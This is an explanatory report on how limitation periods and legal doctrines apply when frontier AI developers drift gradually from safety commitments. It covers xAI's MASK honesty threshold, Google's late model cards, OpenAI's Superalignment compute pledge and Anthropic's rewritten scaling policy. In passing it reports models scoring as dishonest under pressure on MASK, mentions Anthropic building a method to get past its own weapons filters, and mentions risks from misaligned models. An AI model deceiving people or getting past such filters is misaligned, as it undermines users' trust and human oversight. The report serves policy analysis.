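# Holding AI developers to safety commitments when violations accumulate gradually

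## Safety commitments, gradual drift and legal time limits

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples, and xAI now also qualifies. These companies have made many safety commitments, which are promises about how they will test their models, which safeguards they will apply, what they will report and how they will govern themselves. Most of these commitments are voluntary, but a few are backed by law.

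Legislatures set deadlines for almost every civil claim, so anyone who wants to hold a developer to a commitment in court must sue in time. Those deadlines work best for a wrong that happens on a known day, such as a car crash or an unpaid invoice. Safety commitments often fail gradually, as when a company publishes one report late, reads a clause more narrowly the next year and rewrites it the year after. By the time the change is large enough to worry a regulator, the early steps may be too old to sue over, and nobody may be able to say which step broke the commitment.

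### Pledges, frameworks and statutes

The loosest form of commitment is a public pledge. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but the administration announced no means of enforcing it.

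The September agreement set no deadlines, but the companies accepted some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The pledge is still voluntary, but a company without an external auditor on 1 January 2027 will have missed a specific deadline. The pledge sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and the companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

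A safety framework is more exact. It is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the core of most frameworks as "if-then commitments", under which the company takes a specified step if a model reaches a capability threshold set in advance. Amazon's framework, for instance, has thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for offensive cyber operations and for automated AI research. Microsoft's framework sorts models by risk level, allowing deployment at low or medium risk and requiring further review and mitigation at high or critical risk. Developers commonly evaluate a model's capabilities, add safeguards, and then assess the remaining risk, often by having people attack the model to find its weaknesses.

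The developer writes its own framework, interprets it and can revise it. A statute can limit that freedom by requiring the developer to follow what it has published, as California's SB 53, passed in 2025, does. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind that law, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. Lawmakers in New York and Illinois have followed with similar schemes. The company still writes most of the text that the state enforces, so a change of wording can matter as much under a statute as under a voluntary framework.

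Voluntary commitments can also have legal consequences. If a developer's model injures someone, the victim can sue for negligence, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of carelessness. Breaking a pledge that no one can enforce directly may therefore count against a company later if most of its competitors kept to the same practice. The victim must prove the injury and its cause, and must sue before the deadline for negligence claims.

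### Discrete breaches and gradual drift

A discrete breach is a single failure that can be dated. If a developer promised a safety report with every release and then released a model without one, it broke its promise on the day of the release. Gradual drift is a series of small departures from a commitment that add up to a large one, though no single step is plainly the breach. Drift can happen in at least four ways, and several can happen at the same company at once.

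One is late or partial performance. The developer may do what it promised three weeks late, and the next time two months late, or it may commission the outside audit but leave biological risks out of the auditor's brief. Each lapse usually has a reason, often a fair one.

A commitment can also drift when the company interprets the same words more narrowly. A promise to test every "new model" covers much less if staff come to classify most releases as updates of an existing model. Outsiders can notice this drift only by comparing the published text with what the company does, and they seldom see enough to make that comparison.

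When a developer rewrites a safety commitment, outsiders can compare the versions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) followed xAI and Google DeepMind through revisions of their frameworks and found some changes that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. In one case, a February version stated what the company "would" do, and the next version introduced discretionary language in several places. The paper notes that a company may have learned that its original commitment was badly calibrated, or may have simplified the public document while tightening its internal practice. It concludes that outsiders have trouble telling adaptation from weakening without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Companies can also announce a revision without disclosing every change. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares earlier and later wordings,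 records a case in which a commitment to delete model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) disappeared from a framework. In its announcement, the company mentioned removing hard unilateral commitments as a class but did not mention that one.

Finally, a company can keep a commitment unchanged but change the organisation that made it. A commitment to have an independent committee review safety is weaker once the company has changed who appoints the committee or what the committee can block. The best-known dispute of this type is over OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit structure, which Elon Musk challenged in *Musk v. Altman*.

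To judge whether a developer has drifted from a commitment, an observer needs a baseline, a fixed version of the commitment to compare with later conduct and later versions. The choice of baseline strongly affects the judgment, because this year's framework may look like a routine edit of last year's but a different promise from the one made three years ago. A departure from the baseline is not always wrong. Tests that took a month in 2024 may take a day with better tools, and a developer that kept to the old schedule would be wasting time.

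### When the clock starts

A legal claim accrues when it comes into being, and the limitation period is the time the claimant then has to sue. The Supreme Court of California's *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), a dispute over copier bills, sets out the ordinary rule for accrual and most of its exceptions. Ordinarily, a claim accrues once there has been a wrong, a harm, and a causal link between them. Courts and legislatures adjusted this rule because it works badly for wrongs that repeat and wrongs that the claimant cannot see.

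Two rules apply to repeated wrongs, and they give very different results. Under the continuing-violation doctrine, a court treats a linked series of acts as one wrong and starts the time limit at the last act, so a claim filed in time for that act also covers all the earlier ones. The reasoning fits gradual drift rather well. Some injuries build up from small harms, none of which might support a lawsuit alone, and a claimant should not have to sue over each one to keep the right to complain later. Courts usually apply the doctrine to workplace harassment. The acts must be similar and reasonably frequent, and a claimant who understood each wrong as it happened may not be able to use the doctrine. The California judges refused it to a customer who had been recording the disputed copies since 2002.

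Under separate accrual, which California calls continuous accrual, each new breach of a recurring duty starts its own limitation period. The claimant can sue over breaches within that period but not over older ones. For example, an employee who has been underpaid for six years and faces a two-year limit can recover only the last two years of unpaid wages.

The main exception for hidden wrongs is the discovery rule, which starts the clock only when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the wrong. A claimant "should have known" once they learn facts that would lead a reasonable person to investigate. This is called inquiry notice, and it starts the clock even if the claimant never investigates. Courts also pause the clock for concealment, where the defendant's deception caused the delay. The Supreme Court of California ties this exception to deceptive conduct, so a developer that publishes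 false testing figures is in a weaker position than one that publishes none.

Some legislatures add an outer limit, or statute of repose, a final deadline that runs from the defendant's last wrongful act even if the harm is discovered late. Justia's *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014) summarises the US Supreme Court's explanation that an ordinary limitation period encourages claimants to be diligent, whereas an outer limit reflects a legislative judgment that defendants should be free of liability after a certain time. The case shows that an outer limit can be hard on people who could not have known about the harm. CTS ran an electronics plant in North Carolina from 1959 to 1985, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2014). According to the opinion in vLex's *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger*, neighbours said they learned from the Environmental Protection Agency only in 2009 that their well water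 was contaminated. North Carolina barred such suits more than ten years after the defendant's last act, and the Supreme Court held that federal environmental law did not override that limit.

### The case for deadlines, and the objection to them

Deadlines for lawsuits are old and nearly universal. *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Statutes of Limitation* (Wistrich, 2008) traces most American ones to an English act of 1623. Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, had earlier examined the usual justifications with the law professor Tyler Ochoa, and they found some much better than others. One good justification is that memories weaken and records go missing, so late trials cost more and get more facts wrong. Another is that defendants need certainty, since a company cannot plan, insure itself or decide which records to keep if any old decision may lead to a lawsuit. Courts like to cite diligence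 as a virtue in itself, which impressed Wistrich and Ochoa less, but they gave real weight to its practical effect, the prompt enforcement of the law. They added a less frequently mentioned reason, that a court holding a late trial is tempted to judge old conduct by new standards.

These considerations all apply to frontier developers, some of them especially strongly. Engineers change employers often, and companies retire models within a year or two, so it could be very hard to establish in 2031 how a company tested a model in 2024. Standards for adequate testing also change quickly, so there is a real danger of judging old tests by newer standards. Of these considerations, prompt enforcement most clearly serves the public as well as the company, because an early suit over a small departure from a commitment might prevent larger ones.

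The standard objection to time limits is that they reward slow or hidden wrongs. If the clock starts with the first small breach, a company can commit one too trivial to sue over, wait for the time limit to pass, and then commit more serious breaches without being liable. The Supreme Court of California called this result "immunity in perpetuity" and gave it as the reason for separate accrual. The court added that a defendant who is still committing the wrong has little claim to be left in peace. Hidden wrongs raise a similar problem because a company that conceals a breach well is more likely to escape liability before anyone discovers it.

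The exceptions answer much of this objection, but Wistrich points out that they also create uncertainty about when the period begins (under the discovery rule) and whether it is still running (under rules for pausing the clock). Parties then spend money arguing about dates. Wistrich also thinks the basic design is wrong, because a claim keeps its full value until the last day of the period and is worth nothing the day after, although the harm from delay (lost evidence, unsettled plans) builds up gradually. Wistrich would have the value of a late claim shrink step by step instead. Even a legislature that does not go that far can see that a single-day cutoff is poorly suited to a wrong that took three years to happen.

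### An invented example: twelve weeks of testing

Suppose that a developer promises 12 weeks of safety testing before each release, and that the law lets a regulator sue if the developer breaks the promise. The developer releases a model every six months from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2030, and tests the seven models for 12, 11, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 weeks. Testing never falls by more than two weeks from one model to the next, but the last model gets ten weeks less than promised. The regulator learns of the testing times on 1 March 2031 and sues on 1 June 2031, under a two-year limitation period. Which of the six short tests can it sue over?

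| Release | Weeks tested | Clock starts at first shortfall | Separate accrual | Continuing-violation doctrine | Discovery rule | Discovery rule with three-year outer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 12 | no breach | no breach | no breach | no breach | no breach |
| 1 July 2027 | 11 | too late | too late | in time | in time | too late |
| 1 January 2028 | 10 | too late | too late | in time | in time | too late |
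| 1 July 2028 | 8 | too late | too late | in time | in time | in time |
| 1 January 2029 | 6 | too late | too late | in time | in time | in time |
| 1 July 2029 | 4 | too late | in time | in time | in time | in time |
| 1 January 2030 | 2 | too late | in time | in time | in time | in time |
| **Short tests within reach** | | **0** | **2** | **6** | **6** | **4** |

If a single time limit covers every shortfall and runs from the first one, it starts on 1 July 2027 and ends on 1 July 2029. The regulator is then 23 months late for everything, including the release with two weeks of testing, which took place six months after the time to sue over it had ended under this rule. That result is difficult to defend, and the standard objection applies most strongly to this version of time limits.

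Under separate accrual, the regulator can sue only over conduct in the two years before it filed, so it can pursue two of the six tests, those for releases from 1 June 2029 onwards. The rule is stronger than that count suggests because the developer's conduct got steadily worse. The last two releases account for 18 of the 31 weeks of testing it skipped across all six.

A court that applied the continuing-violation doctrine would treat the six short tests as one wrong that ended on 1 January 2030. The regulator would have until 1 January 2032 to pursue all six, but would first have to persuade the court that the releases form a linked series. That seems feasible, because the releases broke the same promise in the same way at regular intervals. It would be much harder to show a linked series if a developer published one report late, then rewrote a clause and then replaced its safety committee,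 even if those steps together did more damage.

The discovery rule also lets the regulator sue over all six, because the time limit runs from 1 March 2031, when the regulator learns the facts, to 1 March 2033. This assumes that the regulator had no earlier reason to investigate and that the court allows a public agency to use the rule. The US Supreme Court did not let the Securities and Exchange Commission use it in a fraud case in 2013.

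With an outer limit of three years from each release, the regulator loses any claim over a release before 1 June 2028, however well the developer hid the violation. The tests of 11 and 10 weeks drop out, and the remaining four account for 28 of the 31 missing weeks. In this example, the outer limit therefore gives the developer certainty about its oldest releases while the regulator loses only 3 missing weeks from its case. The result is sensitive to the filing date, however. If the regulator had filed two months later, on 1 August 2031, it would have kept three tests under this rule and only one under separate accrual.

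The example is easier for the regulator than most real disputes would be, because the promise contains a number. If the developer had promised "adequate" testing, the parties would first have to argue about whether 10 weeks was adequate, or 8, and so about when the breach began, which every date in the table depends on.

If the developer had published the testing time with each release, the regulator could have compared "11 weeks" with the promised 12 and would have been on inquiry notice that same day. The discovery rule would then start the time limit at each release, as separate accrual does, and the regulator could sue over only two tests instead of six. It might also lose the continuing-violation doctrine, since it could have recognised each shortfall as it happened. A credible press report could also put the regulator on notice. If a newspaper had revealed on 1 February 2029 that the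 developer was cutting its tests, the time to sue over the first four shortfalls would have expired on 1 February 2031, a month before the regulator in the example learned of them.

Publication therefore makes a slow regulator lose four of its six claims, but it also lets an attentive one act much sooner. On 1 February 2029, the regulator could have used the published figures to sue over all four shortfalls up to that date, the oldest of which was 19 months old. That would have been before the developer released the two models it tested for four weeks and two weeks.

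## The White House and Seoul pledges as scored by outsiders

The developer in the example promised 12 weeks of testing, so a regulator could count the missing weeks. The pledges companies made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 contain no number like that, and only one of their promises had a deadline. Several outside groups have still tried to score the companies' compliance.

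### What the companies promised

The first pledge, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments. The companies promised to have people attack their models in search of weaknesses (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to make AI-generated audio and images recognisable, to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, to research risks to society, and to build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined the original seven in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, but xAI never did.

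The closest thing to a deadline is the promise to publish a report for every significant new model release, but it sets no time limit for doing so. The July text also covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company whose new model trailed the best could say it didn't have to publish a report. The companies intended the pledge to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A developer could now argue that laws such as SB 53 have ended it, although it is unclear whether a state law would be enough.

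The Seoul pledge drew a more international group. The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, listed 16 companies, including xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. The list later grew to 20, with Nvidia among the additions, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

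These companies did accept one deadline, agreeing to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, which set the date at 10 February 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to set risk thresholds but sets none itself. A company that cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds must not develop or deploy the model at all. Companies may change their approach, but they promised to announce changes publicly and give reasons, which matters a good deal for gradual drift. They also promised to be open about how they carry out the pledge, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that the public benefit doesn't justify.

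### Scores, and what a zero means

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. They scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as "protecting children".

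OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each got 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%.

A company got a point if the researchers found public documents showing that it had done what the indicator describes, and a zero otherwise. A company could therefore get a zero because it did nothing, because it did the work but never wrote about it, or because the search missed its documents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish such information. They still think it fair to score disclosure, since the pledges were public and the companies say they favour transparency. This is a reasonable way to rate openness, but a low score does not show that a company broke its commitments.

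Outsiders have the most difficulty scoring the security of model weights, because a company may guard its weights well without disclosing how. This commitment had the lowest average score, which the paper gives as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, because the text lists its score as zero and the table of scores lists it as 100%.

High scores also need careful interpretation. The commitment on AI-generated audio and images averaged 92.2%, largely because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

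A zero is much stronger evidence of a broken pledge on public reporting than on work a company could do in private, because the companies promised to publish. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for reporting safety evaluations. Some of the other 11 may not have released a model powerful enough for the pledge to cover.

Outsiders can also ask the companies directly. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 *MIT Technology Review* article for which Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. In the July 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, experts graded seven companies using public documents and answers to a questionnaire. The highest grade was a C+. Companies' answers fill some gaps, but the companies choose what to answer, and outsiders can seldom check the answers, whereas assessors with inside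 access could.

In February 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, published a tracker that rated the companies' frameworks for the Seoul pledge. In its press release, which the Journal of Cyber Policy reposted as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI had just issued a progress report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), saying it remained committed to its summit promises. Because the tracker rated the quality of the frameworks, a company could score well without following its own.

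The Midas Project now also compares individual releases with the companies' frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* summarises the project's findings up to early 2026, including the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy. Because the project looks for violations, its findings cannot show how often companies comply. But they include dates, which makes them more useful than a percentage for anyone thinking about time limits.

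### xAI's late framework and its 50% threshold

xAI owed the public a safety framework by 10 February 2025. What it had by then was a draft *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025), which applied only to "future models not currently in development" and had placeholders for thresholds, such as "X% (e.g. 50%)". xAI wrote that it planned to release an updated version within three months. Since xAI (2025) repeated the sentence in a copy dated 20 February, the update was due on either 10 or 20 May. The finished framework bears the date 20 August, about three months after xAI's own target and six months after the summit.

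In the August framework, xAI (2025) set a real threshold for deployment. A model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty by comparing a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

Six days later, xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which describes a new coding model and its test results. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical review of the framework, pointed out that the model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. In the card, xAI said the MASK results did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was weaker than the company's Grok 4 in capabilities that people could misuse, and xAI did not expect it to be widely used as a general assistant. The February draft had similarly allowed that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks on one benchmark.

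Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a coding agent, which acts on a computer instead of just answering questions. The critical review, by contrast, criticizes the threshold because MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". If so, xAI broke a promise but added little danger.

Later models scored close to the limit. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists the model's dishonesty rate as 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it does not. The model therefore passes or fails depending on this setting, and xAI had not specified which setting counts. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, according to Gallagher.

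xAI (2025) kept the threshold when it revised the framework in December and declared that it complied with SB 53. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped it, along with the other numerical limits, and now decides whether a risk is acceptable by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". An observer could go on applying the old 50% limit, but the test itself may have changed. The contents list of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has an entry for "MASK-Rectified", and the changelog of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) records a correction to the MASK result five days after the card first appeared.

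There are at least three possible dates for xAI's breach. It could be 10 February 2025, if a draft full of placeholders does not count as a framework, or May 2025, if a plan to publish counts as a promise. The strongest candidate is the release of Grok Code Fast 1 in late August, because xAI had published both the limit and the score, and anyone could compare them as soon as the model card came out. xAI's June 2026 change is harder to classify. xAI had always reserved the right to revise its framework, but it promised at Seoul to explain such changes, and it gives no reason in the June document for dropping the MASK threshold.

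### Google's reports on two Gemini releases

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Zeff (2025) reported in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* that Google called the release experimental and said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release and two months before general availability. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul pledge, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

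Whether Google was late depends on what counts as a "public release". If an experimental model that anyone can use counts, and a report is due on the same day, Google was in breach from 25 March until at least 16 April. If the duty starts only at general availability, Google was early. Outsiders could see on the first day that the report was missing, but they could not see whether Google had done the testing.

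The second case concerns Deep Think, a Gemini mode that spends longer reasoning. Gallagher recounts that Google released an update on 12 February 2026 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. A Google spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said that the company had also run new evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch.

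A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, in which case the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The inference is plausible, but it does not prove a breach. Google's framework required it to evaluate the update, and Google says it did. If so, Google failed to publish the results promptly, but if it did not run the evaluation, it breached the framework on 12 February. The jump in the score gave outsiders reason to ask questions that day, but only people at Google could know which model was running and how it had been tested.

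### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years, but no outsider could check whether it did. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported from unnamed sources that the team never received its share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

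Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that summer by restating the pledge as a commitment to give at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This differs from the original pledge. It seems to cover a share of all OpenAI's computing power, which has grown enormously since July 2023, but "safety efforts" can include ordinary product safety as well as research on controlling superhuman systems.

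The original wording is also ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023. It might have promised the researchers 20 units for the whole four years, 5 more units each year until they had 20, or 20 units at some point before July 2027. On the first reading, OpenAI fell short as soon as it refused a request that would have kept the team within its 20 units. On the third, the deadline has not passed, although disbanding the team in May 2024 would be strong evidence that OpenAI did not intend to meet it. Staff could have known of a shortfall within months, but the public had no evidence of one until the resignations and would still need OpenAI's internal records to work out what share of computing power safety research received.

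### When a voluntary pledge has legal force

Neither the White House pledge nor the Seoul pledge provides for penalties, and in 2023 VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* described the White House pledge as "not enforceable". General law still allows lawsuits over some broken pledges, and the deadline for suing depends on which branch of law applies.

Deceptive-practices law is the most direct route for a public agency. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and since the late 1990s it has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. States have similar laws. A developer that says it tests every model before release, and does not, has made a false statement about its present practice. A forecast, such as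 xAI's plan to publish within three months, is harder to build a case on unless the company never meant to carry it out. The xAI threshold would also be an awkward case because xAI published the failing score itself and could argue that it deceived nobody.

A contract normally requires an exchange, and the companies received nothing definite for their pledges. A pledge can become binding if the developer writes it into an agreement with a customer, an investor or a government department, and it is then subject to the time limit for contract claims. American courts can also enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, if refusing would be unjust. Members of the public would struggle to show that they changed their plans because of the Seoul text. A researcher who gave up another job to join OpenAI's team because of the 20% pledge would have a better argument, though probably only for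 compensation for the researcher's own losses, not for an order making OpenAI hand over the chips.

A broken pledge is only evidence in a negligence case, which also requires an injury. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that a company cannot always excuse itself by showing that its competitors were just as careless. In a 1932 case, an American court found a tugboat at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at risk. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a cheap test could be negligent even if the whole industry had neglected its pledges.

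Negligence law is more favourable to late claimants because a claim does not accrue until the harm occurs. If a developer fails to test a model properly in 2025 and the model injures someone in 2028, the victim's time to sue starts in 2028 at the earliest. Unless an outer time limit has expired, the victim can still use the pledge broken in 2025 as evidence. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their old test records, but Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of liability could also discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks. They suggest that legislatures require the documentation or let it count in the company's favour.

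## Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its safety framework, so its record is useful for examining whether a developer can break a promise by rewriting it. It published the framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any other company had one. Eleven others have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

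### Versions 1.0 to 2.2

The original policy relied on AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Before a model reached the next capability level, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards ready or stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the 2023 policy as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

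The commitment always had an exception. Williams and Freund write that in 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version of the policy, it widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Version 2.0 of the policy took effect on 15 October 2024, a week before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gave Anthropic six months between full rounds of testing, up from three. Anthropic had previously required stricter safeguards for any model able to copy itself and operate on its own, but the new version required only more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic also listed the ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, left some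 basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of its tests, and failed to design one set of tests around the safety margin it had promised. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this commitment in version 2.1 of the policy, on 31 March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under the third level of safeguards (ASL-3), came out 52 days later.

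The last change before Claude Opus 4's release came eight days earlier, in version 2.2 on 14 May 2025. ASL-3 requires Anthropic to protect model weights from thieves, and the company had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly employees working for a very capable foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. Anthropic explained that people seeking biological weapons were more likely to get past a model's filters than to steal its weights, and that few employees could steal them anyway. This argument is reasonable, but a company that had discovered it could not meet the old standard in time would have made the same edit, so outsiders cannot tell from the log whether this was Anthropic's reason.

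### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, 19 days after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and 15 weeks before the release of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic removed its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and stopped setting out safeguards two levels ahead. It had previously committed to making security for future models strong enough to stop governments from stealing their weights. It now recommends this level of security to the whole industry, but "cannot commit to following" the recommendation alone. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the new text.

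Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, which include access controls, security for model weights and filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also kept an executive responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations and a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, so it weakened only its promises about future models. They explain that the old policy set strict future requirements that Anthropic could relax if competitors did not follow, while the new one sets looser requirements that Anthropic tightens if competitors tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

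The policy still requires Anthropic to delay under some conditions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it must hold that model back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it must match their safeguards before going ahead. Applying either condition requires information about competitors' unpublished work, which Anthropic warns it will often lack.

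In exchange, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic calls "public goals" rather than "hard commitments". Some have target dates. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting past its own weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Based on its own assessment, Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early.

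The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers public models and some internal ones, and Anthropic must explain there why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. An outside reviewer must examine the report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. A senior Anthropic official, the board or the company's trust decides whether the cuts are that extensive.

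### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of a broken promise

Anthropic's main reason was that its promise did not bind its rivals. If it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement of version 3.0 that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It also noted that governments had moved slowly, and that RAND, a research institute, considered the strictest security standard "currently not possible".

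The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that its models were dangerous, since an admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. For example, on 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but conceded that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to publish a detailed account of the dangers of misaligned models and how it had reduced them. Two weeks later, Anthropic abolished the threshold. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the evaluation nonprofit METR, later concluded that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

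Critics regard version 3.0 as a broken promise. A company that promises to pause sacrifices nothing until it reaches the point where it must pause, and the promise is worth having because the company will then face competitive pressure to continue. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". On a narrow reading, it did not break its promise, because the condition for a pause had not yet arisen. But it withdrew the promise before keeping it would have required any sacrifice.

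The exception for reckless rivals weakens the charge that Anthropic broke its promise, since the company had never promised to pause regardless of what others did. Williams and Freund, who largely accept Anthropic's reasons, respond that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and did not correct people who took it that way. They also expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. The published texts better support the accusation that Anthropic misled people about how firm the promise was than the accusation that it broke the promise.

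### The moving threshold for automated research

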